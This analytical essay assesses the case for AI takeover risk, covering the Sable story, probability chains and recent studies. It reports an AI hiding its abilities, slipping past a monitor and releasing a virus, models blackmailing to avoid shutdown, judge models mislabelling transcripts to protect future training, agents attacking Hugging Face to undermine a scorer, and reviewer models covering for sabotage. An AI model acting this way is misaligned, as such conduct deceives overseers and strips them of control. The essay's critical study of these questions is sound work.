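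The standards of stating assumptions and declaring a purpose apply to arguments as well as to scenarios. Plausibility is harder to apply, because readers judge a storyline by whether each event seems to follow naturally from the one before, and a sound argument can fail that test. Someone may find a machine that cares only about paperclips ridiculous and still agree that, if one existed and nobody could stop it, it would use up what we need to live. The premises must be true for the argument to support conclusions about the real world, but a reader can check them one at a time, without imagining a sequence of events.

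Planners write several scenarios because they don't know which future will arrive, but someone checking an argument needs only one case, however unlikely, in which every premise is true and the conclusion is false. Thorstad's AI that values human tea-drinking slightly too highly is an example. It could be far more capable than us, have a goal its makers didn't intend, benefit from resources and be impossible to stop, and it could still leave people in charge of their own affairs. So the five premises show only that AI could disempower humanity.

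*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) reads the argument purely as a picture of the future. It compares MIRI's problem statement with two hopeful visions, one in which intelligence, energy and abundance feed one another until scarcity ends, and one in which communities together create a more just society. This is a reasonable way to study how MIRI's words affect politics, and MIRI wants to change policy. But the sentence it quotes from MIRI is about what a misaligned superintelligence would do, and comparing visions can't show whether superintelligence would be misaligned or whether a misaligned one would win.

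### Who will build it?

Nordmann's complaint about treating an "if" as a prediction applies to the argument about goals, because somebody has to show that people will build the systems it describes. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's central claim is about what would happen if developers built superintelligence with anything like current techniques. But they also write that superintelligence "will predictably be developed at some point", and that prediction needs its own defence.

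Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, finds three grounds in the book for expecting superintelligence. Executives at some AI companies plan to build it and stand to profit, companies could use AI to automate AI research, and nothing in physics limits silicon minds to the level of biological ones. The physics argument establishes only that superintelligence is possible. Aeroplanes and nuclear weapons once seemed unattainable, but we remember them because they succeeded. Physics also permits commercial fusion power, which governments have wanted for decades and nobody yet sells. The executives' plans show that people will try to build superintelligence. Only the prospect of automated research bears on whether they will succeed, and that depends on how much of the research AI systems can take over.

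This is a good case that rich companies will try hard to build superintelligence and that nobody knows of a barrier, but a weaker case for "predictably". Yudkowsky and Soares also campaign for a treaty to stop development, so they must think governments could still prevent anyone from building it. A reader who is 95 per cent sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, and thinks there is an even chance of anybody building it this century, should put the chance of that disaster this century at about 48 per cent.

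The orthogonality thesis doesn't belong on any of Brey's three levels, since it is about possible minds rather than a particular technology. The premise that people will build dangerous systems is about artifacts, so it depends on investment, customers and law. The premise that humans couldn't stop such a system is mostly about applications, because it depends on who runs the system, with which safeguards and in what sort of economy. Brey wanted forecasts for both levels, so an advocate can't defend either premise by reasoning about possible minds.

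### Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares do describe how a takeover might go. Three chapters of their book follow Sable, an AI that a company named Galvanic trains in the near future. Sable has a human-like long-term memory, reasons mostly in strings of numbers instead of words, and performs better the more chips it runs on. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes for a video retelling, describes Galvanic running Sable on 200,000 chips for sixteen hours, long enough for more than a trillion units of thought. If each were worth one English word, a person would need fourteen thousand years to think them all.

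During those hours Sable gradually starts thinking in a new idiom, and the safeguard that should have raised an alarm doesn't. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the problems it has been working on, but holds back to avoid attention. It also knows that Galvanic will train it further on its answers, so it repeats the thoughts it wants its successors to have.

In the rest of the plot, as Alexander summarises it on Astral Codex Ten, copies of Sable find one another after the company releases a smaller version. They steal the numbers that make up the full model, pay for computers with stolen cryptocurrency, and recruit people, some of whom believe Sable is their boyfriend. Sable doesn't kill everybody yet, because the data centres would stop without maintenance. Instead it releases a virus that feels like a mild cold and gives each victim, on average, twelve kinds of cancer a month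 later. Desperate governments give it computing power to look for cures, and companies use AI to replace sick workers. Once Sable has enough robots to keep the data centres running, or has invented nanotechnology, it no longer needs humans.

The Sable story would be a poor forecast. Kraus points out that the rest of the world barely reacts. Galvanic does no real safety testing, governments have no meaningful AI regulation, and intelligence agencies that detect Sable's cyberattacks blame human hackers. The plague lasts for years without anyone suspecting an AI. He adds that the story shows where people could intervene, for example by tightening security at AI companies and biology laboratories, or by having cheap AI models check a more capable one for signs of malice.

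In *One Extinction Scenario*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that their story about Sable "isn't a prediction". They add that each choice may seem plausible by itself, but that any particular path becomes very unlikely after a few choices. This disclaimer answers Kraus's complaint as far as it concerns realism. It doesn't cover their further statement that they gave Sable several options where they could, to illustrate that the story ends badly however it goes. They chose the options and wrote the results. A sceptic writing the branches might have Galvanic notice the strange idiom and switch Sable off.

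AI in Context's retelling usefully changes the details of the story, so that Sable reasons in words, runs in many separate copies and retrains itself, much as a scaled-up version of current models might. AI in Context concluded that a risky situation may not require a major breakthrough in design. The plot evidently works without the technique Alexander objected to, which makes Sable much more capable on more chips. But he objected because the technique let one AI leap ahead, whereas he expects many competing AIs to improve gradually. A harder test would put a dozen rivals of similar ability into the story and see whether Sable still wins.

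### The ice cube

Yudkowsky and Soares say that an outcome can be easier to predict than the pathway to it, because many paths can lead to the same place. They give the example of an ice cube in hot water, which we know will melt even though we can't predict where each molecule will go.

One can work out why. Put 20 grams of ice at 0 °C into an insulated cup holding 200 grams of water at 80 °C. Melting a gram of ice takes 334 joules, and a gram of water gives up about 4.18 joules for each degree it cools. To melt all the ice, the water has to cool by

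$$\frac{20 \times 334}{200 \times 4.18} \approx 8\ ^\circ\text{C},$$

and it can cool much further than that. The calculation doesn't mention the path of any molecule. If the water starts at 5 °C, the same calculation shows that more than a third of the ice will remain, although the molecules can move in a vast number of ways there too. So the number of paths doesn't settle the matter. We can predict the melting because we have a theory that identifies which quantity matters, and experiments have confirmed it many times over.

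The argument about AI has no theory of that kind. The nearest equivalent is a set of theorems about power, which count the goals that favour staying switched on. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad raises five challenges to many of these theorems and shows how the challenges apply to both the result by Turner and colleagues and a 2015 model by Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. Even if somebody met those challenges, researchers would still have to test whether trained systems fit the theorems' definitions, as physicists measured the heat that ice absorbs.

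A chess match is a fairer comparison, since it has an opponent who tries to win. The standard rating formula gives a player rated $D$ points above her opponent an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}},$$

which is 99 per cent for a gap of 800 points. A spectator can predict her victory without knowing any of her moves. There is no deep theory behind this prediction, only a long record of games. An advocate could therefore do without the equivalent of thermodynamics if there were a record of contests between humans and systems that outmatch them at everything. Nobody has one, and the risk is that the first such contest would also be the last.

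The ice cube example shows that we can predict some outcomes without describing the path to them, contrary to a rule that some critics seem to rely on. It isn't evidence that AI takeover is one of those outcomes.

### Steps and routes

Ten steps at 80 per cent each come to only about 11 per cent, and the Sable story has more than ten. Separate routes to the same outcome have the opposite effect. If there are five, each with a 10 per cent chance, then the chance that at least one of them occurs is

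$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41.$$

Both calculations assume independence. If each step is estimated separately and the steps tend to succeed or fail together, the chance of all ten could be as high as 80 per cent. If each 80 per cent already takes the earlier steps as given, the 11 per cent is correct without assuming independence. The five routes could also depend on one another. Suppose all five need AI systems that can evade human supervision, such systems have an even chance of existing, and each route has a 20 per cent chance if they do. Each route still has a 10 per cent chance overall, but if the routes are otherwise independent, the chance of at least one falls to about 34 per cent. If the routes always occur together or not at all, it is 10 per cent.

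An advocate would need 29 independent routes of this size to reach 95 per cent. Certainty about the outcome therefore has to come from a general reason why most routes would work, not from a list of ways it might happen, so the argument still depends on its premises.

### Carlsmith's chain

The premises also form a chain. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a probability that assumed the earlier ones were true, then multiplied the probabilities. The systems he considered outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Soares gave his own figures "off the cuff" in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

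| By 2070 | Carlsmith, 2021 | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 100% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive | 40% | 90% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage | 65% | 95% |
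| 5. This scales up until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | about 5% | about 69% |

Carlsmith's original figures are out of date, since he raised his total estimate to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. He also described it as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could occur even if some of his six premises were false.

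Soares thought the method pushed the answer down, because people who want to look reasonable give each uncertain step something near 50 per cent. Multiplying six such steps gives 1 in 64, or about 1.5 per cent, and multiplying three gives 12.5 per cent, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5 per cent was between those numbers, and Soares suspected that the method had produced it. Yudkowsky had earlier named this the multiple-stage fallacy and warned that a motivated sceptic would be tempted to list more stages. His example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people for later revival, would work. Kaufman quoted the criticism in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, on his blog jefftk, and agreed that people can misuse the method.

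The number of steps does depend on who divides the argument. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which maps its own claims onto Carlsmith's, adds the precondition that some systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are in training. Anyone who gave this precondition its own probability below 100 per cent and left the other figures unchanged would get a lower overall probability without any new evidence.

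A more serious problem is that people forget to update as they go down the list. Soares cites the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, supposed a 50 per cent chance at each, and arrived at about 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination. Carlsmith suggested that a good analysis would have brought out the underlying factor, that Trump might be a very effective campaigner. Suppose there was a 20 per cent chance of that, and that an effective campaigner clears each stage with 90 per cent probability and any other candidate with 40 per cent. Each stage then looks like an even bet:

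$$0.2\times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.5.$$

But the chance of clearing all six is

$$0.2\times 0.9^6 + 0.8\times 0.4^6 \approx 0.11,$$

which is seven times the 1 in 64 that one gets by multiplying halves. Anybody who had watched him clear five stages should have put the sixth at about 87 per cent.

Carlsmith accepted much of this but denied that dividing an argument into steps is a mistake, because some claims really are conjunctions. If somebody predicts that you will win the lottery and shortly afterward be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, it makes sense to multiply the probabilities of those events. He also doubted that his own premises were closely linked, since how easy alignment turns out to be has little to do with how soon powerful AI arrives.

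Soares answered that survival could just as well be treated as a chain of requirements. Perhaps humanity needs at least twenty years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a careful research culture. If these have probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, the chance of survival is 22.5 per cent. Carlsmith replied that people might survive without all three. He is right, and Soares makes the same objection to the chain for catastrophe, since either side can make an outcome look unlikely by requiring many things for it.

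The objection is to how people choose the conditional probabilities, since the rule for multiplying them is correct. It gives a reason to distrust Carlsmith's 5 per cent but no reason to believe 69. The table is still useful because it shows where the two men disagree, which a reader couldn't easily have learned from the Sable story. If Carlsmith used Soares's figures for the third and fifth premises and kept his own for the rest, his total would rise from 5 per cent to 27. They differ mainly about how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power, and whether systems that do could defeat everybody else.

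### "But how?"

Many people who hear the warning ask how AI would actually kill everyone, and Critch and Tsimerman (2025) wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* to answer them. They sort events in which AI is involved and almost all humans die into five categories: deaths that nobody intended, and deaths intended by states, by institutions, by individuals or by an AI system. They call the categories exhaustive, but this is true by definition and is not evidence of how probable any of them is. They present the events as possibilities that people can avoid.

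Each category has a story. In the one where nobody intends harm, robots become the main workers, customers and voters, farmland goes to solar panels, and people starve. In the story about states, governments program their red lines into drones, and one violation sets off a series of automatic attacks. In another, a robotics company at war with its own government releases a pathogen, hoping to use the vaccine to bargain. A group of terrorists rehearses an attack in simulated worlds until it works. In the last, a social media AI realises that somebody might switch it off, bribes and frightens an employee into stealing a more general system, and uses that system to take over the internet.

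Some of the dates in the stories have passed. In the story about the robotics company, AI companies automate most of their research in 2025, which did not happen. That counts against the story as a forecast but not against the category it illustrates. In three of the five categories, the killers are people. The story without any intent to kill doesn't require any machine to have a wrong goal. Only the last category illustrates the structural argument, with an AI system that seeks skills and resources because they help it stay in operation. Someone convinced by the other four has learned that AI could be involved in a catastrophe, but hasn't yet learned anything about the orthogonality thesis or instrumental convergence.

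Every story except the one about terrorists requires machines to have taken over much of the physical work that humans do now. The chance that any of those stories comes true can't be higher than the chance that this shared requirement is met. Sceptics can therefore ask how likely the requirement is and how soon it might be met, instead of refuting each story separately.

Jacob Coxon faced this question after he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. According to Gulf News, he wrote later that month that he needed to "work on" explaining how AI would end humanity, and that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios". His resignation posts, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, had described abilities instead of scenarios. He expected systems that could hack anything, transform any field overnight and "acquire real power and resources".

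We can't tell from his difficulty alone whether nobody has a route that works or whether there are many routes and each one sounds far-fetched when spelled out. The second is possible because every detail added to a story makes the whole story less likely.

It is unfair to demand an exact route from someone who claims only that a system able to outthink all of us would find a way to defeat us. A beginner can expect to lose to a grandmaster without knowing which moves the grandmaster will use. But this reply assumes that the system would outmatch us in the world and not just at thinking, which critics such as Hanania dispute. For them, a few rough routes that survive questions from virologists, power engineers and security experts would be evidence for that assumption. The routes would have to be possible, but they wouldn't have to be predictions.

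The demand is also fair when somebody has to decide what to protect. According to Gulf News, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, examined whether AI could cause a nuclear war. They concluded that it currently couldn't, because of the safeguards in command and control systems, but that this might change if AI became part of the decision chain or gained unauthorised access. A government can act on that finding without knowing whether nuclear war is the most likely route.

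A claim that includes a date or a probability needs still more support. Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance at more than 10 per cent within ten years. These are forecasts, so the standards for forecasts apply. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Coxon told CNN current models pose no risk of extinction. He should therefore explain what would have to change first, though not in a plot as detailed as Sable's. The change he fears is a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. Outsiders could check for that each year if the companies published how much of their research AI systems do and how much of that work people still review.

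## Do real AI systems support the argument, or only resemble the story?

The most widely used AI systems began as programs that predict text, and their developers did not design them to maximise any one thing. A critic can therefore accept the structural argument as reasoning about possible machines while doubting that it describes these systems.

Andrew Brown, a writer who draws on an AI practitioner called Sam, thinks the paperclip story fits an older generation of AI. The reinforcement learning that produced game-playing programs credits or blames every move for its part in the final result. In the basic training of a language model, the program assigns a probability $p$ to the word that actually comes next in a piece of text, and its error is

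$$-\log p.$$

The formula has no term for what happens ten words later, let alone next week. Brown concludes that language models have no concept of a final goal, which would make the premise that AI systems will pursue goals false for them.

He is right about the formula, but it doesn't settle how the trained program behaves. To predict the next line of a letter from a man trying to recover a debt, a program has to continue his attempt. Developers also train language models further. As Brown explains, they can run the code a model writes and reward the model when the code passes a set of tests, so the training again includes a score for the result. He considers the goal of passing tests too trivial to worry about.

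### Imitators, test-takers and rivals

In *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, an essay for AI Frontiers, Salib and Goldstein (2025) agree that the classic picture is out of date. They criticize orthogonality and instrumental convergence, but their criticism is narrower than it seems. They accept that intelligence could in principle grow without any bias towards human goals, so they don't reject the orthogonality thesis. They reject treating an AI's goal as a random draw from all possible goals, because a system that became intelligent by imitating people will probably have roughly human goals. They therefore dispute the step from saying that an AI's goals may differ from ours to saying that they probably will.

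The premise of instrumental convergence is only that resources and continued operation help with most goals. This applies to current chatbots too, since more computing power would help them with most of their tasks. One objection is that it is hard to imagine Claude 4 or GPT-5 neurotically recounting a pile of paperclips and consuming the world in the process. Current chatbots do lack the single-minded drive of the machine in the story, but that is evidence about whether AI systems pursue goals relentlessly, not about whether resources are useful to them.

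Salib argued in 2024 that a rational AI might decline to build a more powerful successor because it couldn't be sure the successor would share its goals. This is a reason to doubt that AI systems will rush to improve themselves. However, the argument assumes that the AI wants to protect its present goals, and Bostrom lists goal preservation as a convergent instrumental goal.

Salib and Goldstein still expect danger, for two reasons. First, companies have moved from pure imitation to reasoning models, which they train to answer hard questions correctly when a computer can check the answers. This resembles the training of AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games with strategies people found alien, and it could pull the models' goals away from human ones. Second, human-like AI could be dangerous because humans are. People sometimes fight over scarce resources, depending partly on what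 each side expects the other to do.

Suppose that peace is worth 1 to each side, striking first is worth 0.6, and keeping the peace while the other side strikes is worth 0. If one side thinks the other will strike with probability $q$, it expects $1-q$ from keeping the peace, so striking pays when

$$1-q < 0.6, \quad \text{that is, when } q > 0.4.$$

Both sides prefer peace, but fear alone could still start a conflict. Salib and Goldstein therefore want the law to let sufficiently capable AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue, so that both sides benefit from cooperating. Their argument keeps the premise that resources are useful but depends very little on the premise about wrong goals, since two sides with ordinary goals can want the same land or electricity.

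### Experiments as stories

In June 2025 Anthropic published "Agentic Misalignment", a set of tests that placed models from several companies in simulated jobs. Some of the models took harmful actions. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from an email that an employee was having an affair and blackmailed him to avoid being shut down.

A sceptic would call this another story. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute point out that, according to the blackmail study's own supplementary material, the scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure. They also complain that a menacing plot can make an ordinary result look sinister. For example, if researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert but also tell it that another is better, it may waver between them, and nobody would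 be alarmed. The same wavering is reported as AI resisting shutdown when the instructions are to finish its sums at all costs and also to shut down.

Summerfield and colleagues compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Enthusiasts collected striking moments, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace later found from recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see. Summerfield and colleagues think that tests of scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals of its own, need the kind of counting and control conditions that Terrace introduced. They don't consider scheming impossible, or even unlikely in future models.

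The usual reply is that one case is enough to show that a behavior is possible. Researchers who had observed a model concealing insider trading in a simulated company called their single example "an existence proof" and drew no conclusion about how often such things would happen. A contrived scenario can provide such a case, but it has to show what its authors claim. In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. Summerfield and colleagues point out that this result is compatible with the hypothesis that models follow instructions.

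An experiment also differs from a parable because its author writes only the set-up. Yudkowsky decides what happens to his fictional aliens, but the researchers at Anthropic had to run the model to learn whether it would blackmail anybody, and could run it again to see how often. Researchers still choose which set-ups to try and which results to publish, so they keep some of the storyteller's control. They have the most control when they search for failures and report the ones they find.

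### The grader who changed the verdict

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a follow-up to Anthropic's 2025 tests, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched in this way and warn readers about it. But one of their experiments has the kind of control condition that Summerfield and colleagues ask for. They asked AI models to judge eighteen transcripts in which another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had refused an instruction on moral grounds. The instructions concerned experiments designed to distress AI systems, or the surveillance of citizens. The judge had to report whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct answer was always no.

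The researchers kept the transcripts the same and changed one sentence of the prompt. In the standard version, the judge read that transcripts it labelled "non-compliant" would become negative training examples, so labelling a refusal truthfully would help train future models not to refuse. In the reversed version, transcripts labelled "compliant" would become the negative examples instead. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4 per cent of 90 calls under the standard version and in 3.3 per cent under the reversed one.

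Changing Lanes' *Book Review*, a critical review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes these figures to "the models" in general and says the transcript's author is punished as a result. The figures are for Opus 4.8 alone, and the "punishment" is use as a negative example. Other models differed a good deal. Claude Mythos Preview mislabelled 85.6 per cent of calls under the standard version and 16.7 per cent under the reversed one. Under the standard version, GPT-5.5 mislabelled 11.1 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.1 per cent. Lynch and colleagues don't conclude that Claude models are worse judges in general, because they chose transcripts about matters that Claude models tend to treat as morally important.

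The researchers tested the experiment the way one can test a story, by reversing one detail, and the outcome changed. Some reasoning transcripts also include a motive. One judge described a truthful label as "training future versions of me to avoid doing what I just did". Such text may not reflect the process that produced the answer, but here it is consistent with the effect of reversing the detail.

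The effect also depended on the wording of the question. When Lynch and colleagues replaced the question with a strict definition that counts any refusal as non-compliance, whatever the reason, Opus 4.8 gave the correct label 92.2 per cent of the time. Mythos Preview's errors fell to 6.7 per cent, mostly because it stopped returning a valid label, which its developers regard as an acceptable way to object. A paperclip maximizer's goal would not change because a term was defined more carefully. But the judges' concern for the outcome persisted in some conditions. With the original question and an explicit option to decline, Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label in 16.7 per cent of calls.

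This result refutes Pinker's objection to the paperclip story, which was that a clever machine would understand what people meant. Several judges understood the request but did something else, writing that the model had technically disobeyed and then labelling it "compliant".

### A hot mess

Evidence against steady goals comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They asked whether AI models fail because they consistently pursue the wrong thing or because their behaviour is erratic. To find out, they gave models the same question at least thirty times and split the error into two parts:

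$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias measures how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much the answers scatter. A model that always picks the same wrong option has only bias. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. In all these tests, the longer a model reasoned or acted, the more incoherent its errors became. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

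Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced AI will more often cause something like industrial accidents than consistently pursue a wrong goal. If so, the premise about goals is weakest for long and difficult tasks, where MIRI considers it strongest.

Their measure has a limit that matters for this conclusion. Take a single pass-or-fail check in the programming tasks, and suppose a model passes it in a share $p$ of its attempts. The bias squared is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, which add up to $1-p$. The incoherent share of the error is therefore

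$$\frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p.$$

If a model passes 99 times in 100, the measure treats 99 per cent of its error as incoherent, even if it carried out a careful plan to escape in the one failed attempt. The measure compares attempts with one another, so it can't detect steady pursuit of a goal within a single attempt. The trend towards incoherence on longer tasks is still evidence against the idea that a system would pursue the same wrong goal every time.

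Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. They argue that only a tiny fraction of the ways a complicated system could behave amount to optimising a fixed goal. This argument has the same weakness as MIRI's lottery tickets, because developers don't pick systems at random and are trying hard to make ones that finish long tasks. Hägele and colleagues also say that their tasks had well-specified objectives, and they worry that where developers reward the wrong thing, consistent error would come to dominate as models improve.

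### What the Hugging Face agents were after

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents, working on a test of their hacking ability, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity, says that most of the attackers were looking for information about the automated scorer so that they could undermine it, not for the test answers.

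Some people saw the paperclip story in the Hugging Face incident. Häggström, in *Going rogue*, accepts that the system was still pursuing its given objective, maximising its score on OpenAI's test. But he finds it misleading to conclude that it "didn't go rogue", because the paperclip maximizer also causes its catastrophe by pursuing the objective it was given. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the attack a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing task-based goals in unintended ways. It argues that early language models had little in common with the paperclip maximizer, but that the old problem returned when companies trained them to complete tasks. It says such a system would "want" to succeed at its current task and also to gain capabilities that make it more successful in general.

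Two writers in Breakthrough Journal disagree, seeing little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. The agents had learned their tactics in training, which rewarded undetected cheating. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks in a poorly secured environment with its standard safeguards switched off. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Belgian university VUB, similarly sees no malicious intentions, only an inadequate system for scoring the agents and detecting what they did.

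The two camps contradict each other less than they appear to, because the writers in Breakthrough Journal explain where the behaviour came from and Häggström describes the form it took. The structural argument doesn't assume volition or malice, so denying that AI systems have them doesn't weaken it. Training that rewards undetected cheating is also a good explanation of how a system could come to pursue a goal its makers didn't intend.

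The two explanations still lead to different predictions. If the agents mainly repeated tactics that had worked in training, better scoring and a secure environment should remove most of the problem. If training gave them a general tendency to acquire whatever helps, new obstacles should produce new and unforeseen tactics. A single incident can't show which explanation is right, and the Breakthrough Journal article blurs the distinction when it says the agents applied what they had learned in novel contexts.

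Cotra is much more alarmed. She feels that the incident is more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She fears that later agents could keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company and gradually take control of its work. Because no AI takeover has happened, her estimate is a judgement and not a finding. She also says that these agents were not trying very hard to be stealthy or to "play the long game". The incident differs from the story in large part because the agents were trying to pass a test, not planning for years.

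### Human faults and alien goals

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases that they think support their theory that AI systems have alien drives. They include the simulated blackmail, a simulated killing by models trying to preserve themselves, a model that regularly cheated on programming tasks, the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", ChatGPT's period of extreme flattery, and chatbots that drove users into delusion. Barnett and colleagues answer that every item on the list is "distinctly human, not alien", since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler himself was human. They add that these behaviours are rare, and that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans, as Yudkowsky and Soares seem to, should also accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans.

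This is a good reply to the claim that an AI's preferences are almost certain to be unlike ours. It is weaker against the structural argument, which requires only that the AI's goals differ from the intended ones. A human blackmailer has human preferences but is still misaligned with his employer. The judges in the grading experiment behaved much like a clerk who falsifies a form to protect a colleague he thinks did the right thing. People might admire such a clerk and still not want him to keep the records. The comparison with superintelligent humans is not very reassuring either, because Salib and Goldstein's second worry was that human-like agents compete, and ordinary people with overwhelming power over others have often used it badly.

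An AI system can also behave like a person while having priorities unlike a person's. *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the Hugging Face agents as "inhumanly narrow" because they acted as if the grader cared only about success at the task, even an impossible one. Human students cheat in exams too, but they usually know that the exam isn't everything. If this reading is right, the agents learned their methods from human writing and their priorities from the scoring, which would fit Salib and Goldstein's warning about training on answers that a computer can check.

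### How far the evidence reaches

The premise that AI systems will pursue goals gains the most support from this evidence. The Changing Lanes reviewer had argued that Yudkowsky and Soares never show that a capable AI must want anything, since a navigation program finds a way round a closed road for the same reason that a chess program defends its queen. The grading experiment led the reviewer to revise this view and call steering by anticipated consequences "not yet a goal, but it's a gesture toward one". This may concede too little, because the argument doesn't require an AI to want anything. The coffee robot disables its switch because a calculation favours doing so, whether or not it has wants. But the argument does require steering that lasts, and each grading judge made only one decision, while the models that Hägele and colleagues tested became less consistent the longer they worked.

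The evidence also supports the premise that goals may differ from the intended ones. The blackmail tests, the judges and the Hugging Face agents are all examples, but they don't reveal what the goals are. A model seeking its grader's approval and a model seeking the intended result behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) therefore tries to distinguish them by changing what a model believes the grader will reward. Without a method like this, observers can't tell how likely training is to produce goals that would be catastrophic in a more powerful system.

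Real systems add little to the instrumental convergence claim that resources and continued operation are useful, which was never seriously in doubt. They do add examples of models pursuing such means, by avoiding shutdown in the simulated company, protecting a pattern of behaviour from retraining, and gathering information about a scorer. None of the models sought resources without limit, and researchers had designed the simulated scenarios to make pursuing such means tempting. So the evidence supports Thorstad's step from "useful" to "pursued", at least over short tasks, but not his Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

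None of these studies tests whether people will build systems that far outperform humans. The premise that humans couldn't stop such a system is the hardest to test, because every system in these studies was weak enough for people to examine afterwards. Correction has also worked to some extent. Lynch and colleagues say that Anthropic has reported substantial progress against misbehaviour in the original blackmail tests. But they also report that when researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test, its rate of blackmail in the original scenario rose from 0 to about 7 per cent. Some of its good conduct therefore seems to have depended on recognising the test.

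The grading experiment also bears on this premise because AI companies increasingly use models to supervise other models. Lynch and colleagues describe how one model could sabotage a training run it objects to, and a second model reviewing its work could fail to report the sabotage because it shares the objection. They found each step in a separate simulation, with different models, and have not seen the two together. Both steps could happen without superintelligence if a company relied on the second model and didn't check its reports.
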